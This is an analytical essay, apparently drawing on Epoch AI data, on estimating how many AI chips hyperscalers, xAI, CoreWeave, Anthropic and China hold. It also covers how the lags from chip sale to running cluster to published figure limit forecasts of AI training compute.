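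Nvidia changed its groups again in May 2026. It now divides data-centre revenue into Hyperscale and a second category called AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise. Hyperscale covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In August, Nvidia moved an unnamed company into Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and revised the earlier quarters to match. The table compares Hyperscale's share in the revised figures with its share in the figures Nvidia published in May.

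| Quarter ending | Hyperscale share, May table | Hyperscale share, August table |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% |

Reclassifying one company raised the hyperscalers' share for the quarter to January 2026 by 13 points. The August table puts their share at 55% for the quarter to July 2026. On a consistent definition, that is a fall from 57%, but comparing it with the 50% published in May would wrongly suggest a rise.

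The new tables don't fit Nvidia's older statements well either. In the May table, Hyperscale accounts for 45% of revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Nvidia said at the time that large cloud providers, presumably excluding Meta, made up just under 50%. The two groups can't have the same members, so Epoch's reading of which companies belong to each is reasonable but unconfirmed.

### Splitting the group among five companies

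In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts estimated that 19% of Nvidia's total revenue came from Microsoft, 9.3% from Meta, 7.5% from Amazon and 5.6% from Google. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

Omdia's total for Nvidia's sales was well below Epoch AI's, so Epoch uses only Omdia's proportions. It scales Omdia's numbers until the five companies account for 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which gives Microsoft 18%, Meta 8.4%, Amazon 7.4%, Google 6.3% and Oracle 4.7%. Epoch chose the 45% to be consistent with Bloomberg, so the similar totals don't confirm either estimate. But the proportions do agree, with Microsoft buying a little over twice as much as Meta in both sets of estimates.

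These are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips that hyperscalers presumably don't buy. Data-centre sales made up about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so Epoch averages the two sets of shares and divides by 0.88. By this estimate, Microsoft accounts for 21% of data-centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

Few companies disclose their purchases. Meta is a partial exception. It said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year. That would have been 12.5% of Epoch's estimate of Hopper sales, close to the share analysts attributed to Meta, but Meta never confirmed that it had met the plan.

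For 2025, Epoch had no comparable analyst estimates, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 68% in the meantime. It looked for shares that would fit Nvidia's statements. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 37% between them in 2024 and Oracle probably had less than 8%, which makes less than 45% for the four cloud companies. Nvidia put the same group at about 50% for much of 2025, so these companies must have gained at least five points. Epoch gives part of the gain to Oracle and part to Amazon and Google. It also raises Meta's share, for reasons to do with capital spending. The 2025 shares are then:

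- Microsoft, about 21%
- Meta, about 13%
- Amazon and Google, about 9% each
- Oracle, 7 to 8%

For the quarter to January 2026, Epoch scales all five down to a total of 53%.

Epoch's 2025 shares add up to just under 60%. That falls between Nvidia's later figures for Hyperscale's share of fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue, which were 55% in the May version of its table and 64% in the August version. This is mildly encouraging, but it can't be a proper test until Nvidia discloses which companies are in the Hyperscale group.

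Amazon's and Google's shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue are the least certain. Both companies bought far more of their own chips in 2025 and may have cut back on Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks both shares stayed above 5%, mainly because The Information reported in January 2025 that each company had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, which is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Buyers later cancelled or delayed some of these orders. Epoch AI also thinks a share as high as 15% is unlikely for either company, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

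### Capital spending as a check

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. Even without a separate figure for AI chips, a forecaster can check whether a buyer's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue would be a plausible part of its total capex.

The table applies each share to Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026, which was $193.7 billion and roughly matches calendar 2025.

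| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Implied spending on Nvidia | Capital spending | Nvidia's part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | $41 billion | $110 billion | 37% |
| Meta, at its 2024 share | 11% | $21 billion | $72 billion | 30% |
| Meta, at its revised share | 13% | $25 billion | $72 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | 7.5% | $15 billion | $35 billion | 42% |
| Google | 9% | $17 billion | $90 billion | 19% |

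Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia hardware made up about 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's capex in 2024. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capex would have fallen slightly. This seems wrong for a year in which Meta's capex grew rapidly, presumably because of AI. If Meta accounted for 13% or 14% of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia's share of its capex would have risen slightly, so Epoch prefers those figures.

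Epoch also sketched a second model, which estimates each company's Nvidia spending directly from its capex. It puts Meta's share at about 11% and Microsoft's at about 18%. Only one of the two uses of the capex figures therefore supports a higher share for Meta, and it seems sensible to allow a few points of error for both companies.

Epoch estimates that Oracle bought 7 or 8% of Nvidia's AI chips. Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's, which alone would suggest 6%, but Epoch raises the share because Oracle leases its data centres and has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment. At 7 or 8%, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, its largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed. The estimate therefore implies that about half of Oracle's new chips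 went to Abilene, which is plausible because the site was built for its biggest customer, OpenAI.

Capex is a much weaker guide to how much Google and Amazon bought from Nvidia. Google's capex was about $18 billion higher than Meta's in 2025, but it included $12 to $13 billion for TPUs, or several times that with the servers and buildings around them. Google could therefore have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, but its capex is also consistent with a wide range of other amounts. Amazon had the highest capex of all, but a large minority of it went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Without a good estimate of Amazon's spending on warehouses and Trainium, it is impossible to tell whether Amazon accounted for 5% or 15% of Nvidia's revenue.

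### Turning a share of revenue into a number of chips

Hyperscalers probably pay less per chip than other customers, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of chip revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5 to 10% less for servers than two groups of neoclouds do. Epoch AI derives a correction from this discount by assuming that those neoclouds are typical of all other buyers.

Let *p* be the price that other buyers pay, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* their share of the market. The average price per chip is:

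average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average would give too few chips, because it actually paid p(1 − d). The estimate has to be multiplied by the ratio of the two prices:

correction = p(1 − hd) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers make up half of the market, so that h = 0.5, then:

- at a 5% discount, the correction is 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026
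- at a 10% discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

*h* is a share of chips, while Nvidia discloses shares of revenue. Correcting for this changes the second result only to 1.053. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold B300s, B200s, H100s and H200s totaling about 2.37 million H100e. The table divides that total among owners using the 2025 shares and a correction of 1.04.

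| Buyer | Share of revenue | Share of chips | H100e acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21.8% | 520,000 |
| Meta | 13% | 13.5% | 320,000 |
| Amazon | 9% | 9.4% | 220,000 |
| Google | 9% | 9.4% | 220,000 |
| Oracle | 7.5% | 7.8% | 180,000 |
| Everyone else | 40.5% | 38.1% | 900,000 |

In Epoch AI's full model, each owner's interval includes the uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, which affects all the owners. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than estimated, Microsoft and Meta would probably both have fewer. Epoch AI therefore warns that overlapping intervals for two companies don't necessarily mean it's uncertain which owns more.

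The calculation leaves out chips designed for China, which American hyperscalers have no reason to buy. It assumes that every hyperscaler buys Nvidia's average mix of the remaining chips, which is a strong assumption when a new generation is coming on sale.

A company that spent $6 billion on Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, when roughly a third of Nvidia's chip revenue came from Blackwell, would have received about 276,000 H100e if it bought the average mix at the Blackwell and Hopper prices used earlier. The same spending, and therefore the same revenue share, would have bought 210,000 H100e if it all went to Hoppers, or 309,000 if half went to Blackwells.

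Epoch responds that hyperscalers may get new chips first, but so do some neoclouds, which Nvidia supports to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers. The error should also shrink over a year or two as every large buyer moves to the new generation. But it could be large again in late 2026. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and nobody outside Nvidia knows how those sales were divided among buyers.

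AMD's chips have fewer buyers, but there is less evidence of how much each one bought. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch treats Meta's and Microsoft's shares as high-end estimates and extends them to 2025, with a range of 30 to 60% for Meta. AMD sold about 200,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2025, so the two ends of Meta's range differ by 60,000 H100e, somewhat more than the effect of a two-point error in Meta's share of Nvidia's sales.

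### xAI and CoreWeave: counting from the data centre

Epoch AI estimates xAI's share by adding up the capacity of xAI's two large sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. They had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 4% of the total Nvidia had sold by then. Epoch counts all of Colossus 2 as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it.

Nvidia's August reclassification might provide another check. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* reports that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thinks the company Nvidia reclassified was SpaceX, xAI's owner. This would make sense, because SpaceX started renting computing capacity to Anthropic in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

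The amounts fit less well. Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, or $2.4 billion, but Nvidia moved $5.2 billion of that quarter's revenue. Over fiscal 2026 it moved $18.1 billion. After subtracting networking and software, that would buy about 870,000 H100e at B300 prices in one year, more than the 550,000 that Epoch attributes to xAI for all years combined. Either xAI had received many chips that weren't running yet, or the revenue Nvidia moved came from a different company.

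CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, discloses much more about its data centres. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW at the end of 2024. If it retired none of its chips from 2023, the power per added GPU was:

(360 MW − 70 MW) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) = 1,472 W

This figure includes each chip's share of the power for the server and other computing equipment. Epoch AI gets almost the same result, 1,454 W, from the specifications of H100 servers, which suggests that nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s.

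In 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity every quarter but no chip counts. Epoch therefore has to convert the added power into chips, and the result depends on which chips CoreWeave installed. In the fourth quarter, CoreWeave added 260 MW to reach 850 MW. The added power would run 177,000 H100s or, at 2,258 W each, 115,000 B300s. The B300s would supply about 290,000 H100e, compared with 177,000 from the H100s.

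Epoch assumes that CoreWeave bought the average mix of chips that Nvidia sold outside China, and allows for installation time. It estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025, with a 90% interval of 237,000 to 258,000. The interval looks too narrow, because it doesn't allow for CoreWeave buying a different mix from everyone else. Still, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

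By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had an estimated 781,000 H100e running, and 852,000 including chips waiting for power. (Epoch also says that 79,000 GPUs were waiting. Its own totals imply only about 23,000, so the larger number may be a mistake.)

### Google's and Amazon's chips, and Anthropic's orders

Epoch AI assigns every Trainium chip to Amazon, since there are no reports of Amazon selling any, and every TPU through 2025 to Google. An error in the sales estimate for either chip therefore becomes an error in one company's holdings. When Epoch AI lowered its count of Trainium2 chips in March 2026, its estimate of Amazon's holdings fell by the same number of chips. Epoch AI also found that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs.

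The rule of assigning TPUs to Google no longer works in 2026. Anthropic had long rented TPUs from Google and planned its next expansion through Google Cloud too, with access to up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity from 2026, according to Computing's *Anthropic plans to train Claude using Google Cloud TPUs and services*. But Broadcom then disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU v7 hardware directly from Broadcom. If Anthropic owns those chips, counting them as Google's would overstate Google's fleet.

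Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with 1 GW of TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI allows about 1,700 W for each chip and its share of the surrounding computing equipment, which gives roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Dividing the $21 billion value of Anthropic's orders by the $12,000 that Google is estimated to pay per TPU v7 would give 1.75 million chips, but this is a worse estimate because the orders probably include complete racks, and Anthropic may pay a higher price or receive some of the hardware after 2026.

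How many of these chips had arrived is only partly known:

- In December 2025, Broadcom's executives mentioned the orders but no deliveries. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Anthropic received few or none that year.
- In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company was "off to a very good start" on the gigawatt for Anthropic. This suggests that deliveries had begun, perhaps in January, but gives no quantity.
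- Between May and July 2026, Broadcom shipped large volumes of the TPU v7 to both Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic overtook Google as its largest customer, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026).

The last of these is good evidence of large-scale deliveries. Suppose Anthropic took half of the roughly 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. A table that assigned them all to Google would overstate Google's TPU purchases by a factor of two and omit about a million H100e of Anthropic's.

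It is less clear whether Anthropic legally owns the chips Broadcom ships to it. In September 2026, Epoch AI still wrote that cloud partners own virtually all of Anthropic's capacity, and it described as complicated the ownership of one data centre apparently linked to the Broadcom order. Another 3.5 GW is due from 2027. Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic will "access" this capacity through Broadcom, and that the companies are discussing the deployment with operational and financial partners. Legal ownership hardly matters for forecasting Anthropic's training runs. It is more important to give these chips their own row, so that nobody counts them under both Google and Anthropic.

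### China

Epoch AI has no separate rows for Chinese companies, only a single "China" category. It includes:

- the H20 and Nvidia's other chips for the Chinese market, along with 10 to 20% of the A100s Nvidia sold before the first American export controls in 2022
- AMD's MI308X, which brought in $390 million in 2025, enough for about 32,500 chips at $12,000 each
- all of Huawei's AI chips, on the assumption that Huawei sold everything it made and exported very little

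Official Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips since 2022 come to only about 400,000 H100e, because the permitted models are slow. These purchases may not grow soon. The American government has approved exports of the H200, but Nvidia had shipped none to China under the new licences by January 2026. In November 2026 Nvidia still assumed it would earn no data-centre compute revenue from China in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

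Smuggling could add more than this. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Grunewald and Fist had earlier estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. American prosecutors have also accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered.

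Some of the text on Epoch AI's pages predates the estimate of smuggled chips and still says that the Chinese figures exclude them. That remains true of the "China" category, but the smuggled chips are now in a separate category, "China (smuggled)", which users of the online explorer have to switch on.

Nvidia has already recorded these chips as sales, so adding them to the world total would count them twice. Epoch assumes that none came from hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, and most seem to have gone through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Moving them into the Chinese category therefore means subtracting them from "Other".

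### Everyone else

"Other" is what remains after Epoch AI assigns chips to the owners it can identify. It contains about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, or a little over 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the smuggled chips are included in "Other", they make up between a tenth and half of it.

Neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda may own most of the rest. Nvidia says about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. Companies own most of these projects, so this revenue overlaps with sales to neoclouds. The other owners include national laboratories and businesses that run their own AI systems. Tesla, for example, reported having the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025.

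Because "Other" is a remainder, it includes the errors from all the other rows. If Epoch has overestimated the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales by three percentage points, "Other" is too small by the same amount, which is more than a tenth of its size.

Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds, industry and enterprises rose 195% in the year to October 2026, to $47.5 billion, while its Hyperscale revenue rose 71%. Forecasters who follow only the five hyperscalers would have missed more than half of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre business. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from neoclouds, so some of the chips these forecasters miss may well be available to the leading developers.

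### Rows that refer to different dates

Epoch AI bases most rows in the owners data on sales. It counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which can be when a server maker receives the chip, before it reaches its final owner. For xAI, Epoch counts mainly chips that are already running, except for some B200s delivered to Colossus 2 in late 2025, which it counted shortly before they started up. For CoreWeave, it took running capacity and added an estimate of the chips in storage at the end of 2025.

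This puts similar purchases in different quarters. Suppose Meta and xAI each receive 100,000 B300s in the spring and switch them on in the autumn. Meta's chips appear in the second quarter and xAI's in the fourth, so xAI seems to be half a year behind. Since "Other" is a remainder, it is 100,000 chips too high in the second quarter and 100,000 too low in the fourth.

The cumulative totals are correct again by the end of the year, so they are safer than quarterly figures for comparing xAI with a hyperscaler. For a quarterly comparison, a forecaster would have to move xAI's chips back to their probable delivery date or move Meta's forward to when they were probably running. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) instead labels each owner's Nvidia GPUs as deployed, installing or announced. But it doesn't convert its GPU counts into H100e, so it can't replace the owners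 data for estimating training compute.

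## Delays between a sale, a working cluster and a published figure

Epoch AI's rows for Meta and xAI can be half a year apart because a chip passes through several companies between the vendor recording its sale and a data centre running it. At any time, a substantial share of the chips in the sales figures can't yet be used for training. Analysts also publish the figures months after the sales, which shortens the advance warning the figures can give.

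### From the factory to a running cluster

TSMC first makes the processor on a silicon wafer. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks. TSMC then mounts the processor next to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), using a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks.

Epoch AI assumes in its methodology that TSMC finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the vendor sells the chip, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks, but its FAQ for the same data gives 12 weeks. A ten-week delay would mean that 77% of the wafers for a quarter's sales were finished in the previous quarter, and a twelve-week delay would raise that share to 92%.

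After Epoch AI counts a chip as sold, the chip often goes to a server maker, which still has to build the server and send it to the owner. I know of no published measurement of how long this takes, and Epoch's figures don't adjust for the delay.

The owner then has to install the server, connect it to the others and supply it with power. CoreWeave gives the best public figures for this step. In May 2025 it described a "~3 month installation time" between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it was completing this step "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). CoreWeave specialises in this work, so other owners may well be slower. Its figures also count only from when the hardware arrives, which can be some time after Nvidia booked the sale.

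Faulty hardware can make the delay longer. Epoch AI notes that buyers cancelled or delayed some early orders for Blackwell racks because of heating problems. According to Nvidia, hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-chip racks a week by April 2025, so the worst of the delay seems to have lasted months rather than years. Orders cancelled before delivery never enter the sales figures, but if a server maker already has the chips when a fault appears, they count as sold even though nobody can use them.

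A power shortage has the same effect. Epoch's totals for CoreWeave at the end of 2025 include about 71,000 H100e in storage waiting for power, or 8% of the company's fleet.

### Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold

Nvidia's inventory comes before these delays, because the company hasn't yet booked the chips as sales. In January 2026 it totaled $21.4 billion, made up of $8.8 billion of finished products, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, which is far below the selling price, so this inventory represents many more chips than the same dollar amount of sales.

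Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of the inventory relates to AI chips. At 75%, AI chips would make up $6.6 billion of the finished products. The 700,000 unsold H200s, which cost about $3,480 each to make, account for about $2.4 billion of this. A B200 costs roughly $6,400 to make, and the B300's extra memory probably adds about $1,500. If the remaining $4.2 billion were mostly B300s, it would be around 550,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.4 million H100e, almost half of what Nvidia sold in the fourth quarter of 2025. Dividing the $6.6 billion by the B300's selling price would give only about 150,000 chips.

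Epoch assumes that Nvidia sells most of its finished and nearly finished chips within about a quarter, which seems reasonable while demand exceeds supply. If that holds, a large inventory of current chips is an early sign of strong sales in the next quarter.

This rule fails when Nvidia can't sell the chips. After the US government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch converts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Because the H20 is slow, these chips amounted to only about 100,000 H100e, but a forecaster counting chips in production would have expected many sales that didn't happen.

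The rule is also weaker for AMD. Its finished inventory roughly doubled during 2025, to $2.2 billion, and its AI chip revenue then fell in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that inventory may have been chips customers didn't want.

### How much of the stock is running

To find the operational stock, a forecaster has to weight each quarter's acquisitions by the probability that the chips are now in use:

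operational stock = sum over past quarters of (chips acquired × probability that they are installed and not yet retired)

Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, 16 million by the end of September and 12 million by the end of June. Each of the last two quarters therefore added about 4 million. Suppose that by the end of the year owners had installed 30% of the chips from the last quarter, 80% of those from the quarter before and all the older ones, and had retired none. The operational stock would be:

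(0.3 × 4 million) + (0.8 × 4 million) + 12 million = 16.4 million H100e

Nobody publishes these percentages, so it is usually more practical to assume that every chip takes the same time, *L* years, to start running. Without retirements, the chips running today are then simply all the chips sold up to *L* years ago. If the total stock grows *g*-fold a year, it was smaller by a factor of g^L at that time. Therefore:

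operational share = g^(−L)

The table shows the result for several growth rates.

| Annual growth of the stock | One-month lag | One-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 2.5-fold | 93% | 80% | 63% |
| 3-fold | 91% | 76% | 58% |

The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so the formula gives 15.2 million H100e running at the end of the year with a one-quarter lag and 11.5 million with a two-quarter lag. Epoch's figures are 16 million, the amount sold by the end of September, and 12 million, the amount sold by the end of June. They differ from the formula's results only because sales didn't grow at a perfectly steady rate and Epoch rounds its totals.

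Growth of 2.5-fold is a better assumption for 2026. If the stock had reached 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, between 25 and 32 million would have been running.

Assuming the same lag for every chip introduces little error. If the stock of chips triples each year and every chip takes one quarter to start running, 76% of the stock is running at any time. If half the chips start immediately and the other half take two quarters, the share is 79%. The average lag matters much more, since raising it from one quarter to two lowers the estimate by about 25%.

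There is little evidence on the average lag. CoreWeave's fleet more than tripled in 2025, and about 92% of it was running at the end of the year. The formula gives a lag of about four weeks, which fits the company's "within weeks". If Epoch AI's other figure of 79,000 GPUs in storage is correct, the lag was at least twice as long. Adding the time a server maker needs would probably bring the total to between one and two quarters for a typical owner, though this is a guess. When Epoch estimates OpenAI's chips, it allows several months between Nvidia's sales and the chips becoming available to OpenAI.

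A change in the lag can also look like a change in growth. Suppose the average lag fell from one quarter to one month during a year in which the total stock tripled. The operational stock would grow 3.6-fold, because owners would be installing that year's chips faster while working through the backlog. A developer could then have much more compute for training than you would expect from its cloud company's purchases, but this would be a one-time gain.

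### Retirement

AI chips probably last between three and six years, according to Epoch AI. Retirement has had little effect on the totals so far. By the same formula, if the stock has been growing *g*-fold a year, chips older than *T* years make up g^(−T) of it. At 2.5-fold growth, 6% of all chips ever acquired are more than three years old, and 0.4% are more than six years old.

Retirement would matter much more if growth slowed for several years. If the total grew 1.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old would make up 30% of it. The installation lag would matter less, since a one-quarter lag would leave only 10% of chips waiting to be installed. A forecaster who kept using today's corrections to estimate the operational stock would subtract too many chips for the lag and too few for retirement.

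### How much warning the published figures give

Purchases can come long before a model and still be of little use if the estimates appear late. The warning that a forecaster actually gets is:

useful lead = time from purchase to model release − time from purchase to published estimate

If we treat all chips sold in the fourth quarter of 2025 as bought in mid-November, a lag of one to two quarters means they would start running between mid-February and mid-May 2026. If a developer then needs another six to twelve months to train, test and release a model, the model would appear 9 to 18 months after the purchase, between August 2026 and May 2027.

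Epoch's January 2026 sales data had only an incomplete row for this quarter, but a forecaster had three better options later in the year.

| Estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 | Date available | Time since purchase | Useful lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's own, from Nvidia's accounts | Late February 2026 | 3 months | 6 to 15 months |
| Epoch AI's estimates by owner | 6 April 2026 | 5 months | 4 to 13 months |
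| Epoch AI's estimates by user | 3 September 2026 | 10 months | −1 to 8 months |

A negative lead means the model might already have been released. For this quarter, Epoch AI's users data, the most relevant to training, gave the least warning. Some of the delay came from building a new dataset, so it might be shorter for the end of 2026.

The lead also shrinks as owners install chips faster. If the lag from sale to use had been one month, the time from purchase to release would have been 7 to 13 months, and the owners data would have given only 2 to 8 months of warning. A forecaster can recover the lost time only by getting the figures sooner.

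The first published figure also sometimes needs correcting. Nine days after releasing its data on chip owners, Epoch AI discovered that it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had added about 1 million H100e to the total, which was only 5% of all the chips ever sold but as much as a quarter of vendors' sales in the fourth quarter of 2025.

A change in the figures can take another quarter or two to interpret. In October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in quarterly sales was slowing further, but the change wasn't statistically significant and might have reflected a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips went on sale. Forecasters need sales figures from later quarters to distinguish between these explanations, and by the time they get those figures, some of the chips in question may already be training a model.

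### Packaging and memory as earlier signals

Chips go into packaging about eight weeks before they are sold, so data on packaging and memory could show a change in sales before the vendor's accounts do. Epoch AI's component data can't be used this way, because Epoch AI estimates how many components each designer used by shifting sales figures back in time. For the end of 2025 it also needed AMD's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, so it finished its estimates well after the chips had been sold.

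A forecaster who wants the earlier signal has to look at the suppliers. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, but analysts estimated it could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Micron and SK Hynix, two of the three main HBM makers, tell investors roughly how much HBM they sell. At least one packaging forecast, Morgan Stanley's estimate of Trainium2 production, proved more accurate than Epoch's estimate.

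These figures are most useful when they cover the component that limits production, and the limiting component changed during 2025. The table shows how much of the world's supply went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four designers that Epoch tracks.

| Period | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | about 64% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

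At the end of 2024, almost all packaging capacity was in use, so an increase in TSMC's packaging capacity probably meant more AI chips soon afterwards. A year later there was spare packaging capacity but hardly any spare memory, so extra packaging lines would have been a poor predictor of the next quarter's sales.

Packaging capacity also misses improvements in the chips themselves. Nvidia used about twice as many CoWoS wafers in 2025 as in 2024, but the computing power it sold nearly tripled. Its spending on HBM also nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Memory was the better guide because the amount needed for a given amount of computing power changes less between generations. An H100 has 80 GB for one H100e, and a B300 has 288 GB for 2.53 H100e, or 114 GB each. (Epoch calculates Nvidia's memory spending from the same chip counts, so the close match isn't independent evidence.)

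Some memory never reaches these designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls took effect. More than a third of the HBM sold that quarter either went to buyers outside the group of four or was unaccounted for. A forecaster using only total memory sales would have overestimated chip production by Nvidia and its American competitors.

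Epoch AI considers its annual component estimates more reliable than its quarterly ones, partly because it has to guess how inventory and packaging capacity changed within a year. This makes the quarterly estimates less useful for finding turning points, even in hindsight.

### Vendors' forecasts

Vendors also give investors a revenue forecast, known as guidance, for the quarter in progress. Nvidia published its guidance for the quarter to January 2026 in November 2025, three months before it reported that quarter's results. Guidance can be accurate even for a new product, as it was for Nvidia's first Vera Rubin sales.

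Epoch AI has used Broadcom's revenue guidance to estimate TPU sales that weren't yet in the company's accounts. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its second fiscal quarter of 2026, with about 40% coming from networking. That left $6.4 billion for custom chips, and Epoch assumed that 85% of this, or about $5.5 billion, came from Google's TPUs. After converting this to calendar quarters, it estimated that 441,000 TPUs were sold in the first quarter, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. Using guidance gives forecasters an earlier estimate, but a rather imprecise one, since the top of the interval is 2.4 times the bottom.

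Networking's share of AI revenue is a particular problem, because guidance for total AI revenue can grow much faster than chip sales. Fierce Network reports that Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its fourth fiscal quarter of 2026, 30% more than in the third. In early 2026, networking's share was expected to rise from about a third to 40% in a single quarter. If it rose that much again between the third and fourth quarters, custom chip revenue would grow by only 17%.

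Guidance is also limited to one quarter ahead, and it says nothing about which customers will receive the chips.

### Announced orders

Orders can give a much longer warning. Anthropic and Google announced their deal for up to a million TPUs in October 2025, seven to nine months before Broadcom's large shipments to Anthropic between May and July 2026. SemiAnalysis says it told paying clients in early August 2025 about a large increase in TPU orders, and named Anthropic as a major buyer in early September. If so, those clients had a further two months' notice.

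Later announcements cover capacity due further in the future. The 3.5 GW due to Anthropic from 2027 was the company's largest commitment up to then, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. CRN reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone planned to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. If all of that power went to TPU v7s, at 1,700 W per chip, it would support about 27 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

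A forecaster shouldn't add such a figure to the expected stock as if it were a sale. In June 2026, Broadcom closed the first part of the financing, $35 billion for a 1 GW deployment that Anthropic had already begun. Most of the 20 GW apparently still depended on later financing. Buyers can also cancel orders or delay delivery, as some did with the Blackwell racks. Announcements rarely give a quarterly delivery schedule, and the chip designer, the cloud company and the developer may each announce the same capacity.

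I'd use announced orders mainly to judge which developers are likely to get the chips, and guidance to estimate how many will arrive in the next few months.

### Watching data centres being built

Satellite images can show whether an owner has finished a building and its cooling equipment, which is hard to learn from financial accounts. The images don't show the chips inside, so analysts have to infer the number of chips from the site's power capacity or from what the owner says, and then judge how much of the equipment is running.

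Estimates for individual data centres give the size and approximate starting date of a particular cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents on 2 September 2024 and 200,000 on 17 February 2025. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana became the largest on 23 June 2025, with about 300,000. Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, slightly faster than the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. Sales figures can't show how much computing power is concentrated at a single site, and that concentration makes a large training job easier to run.

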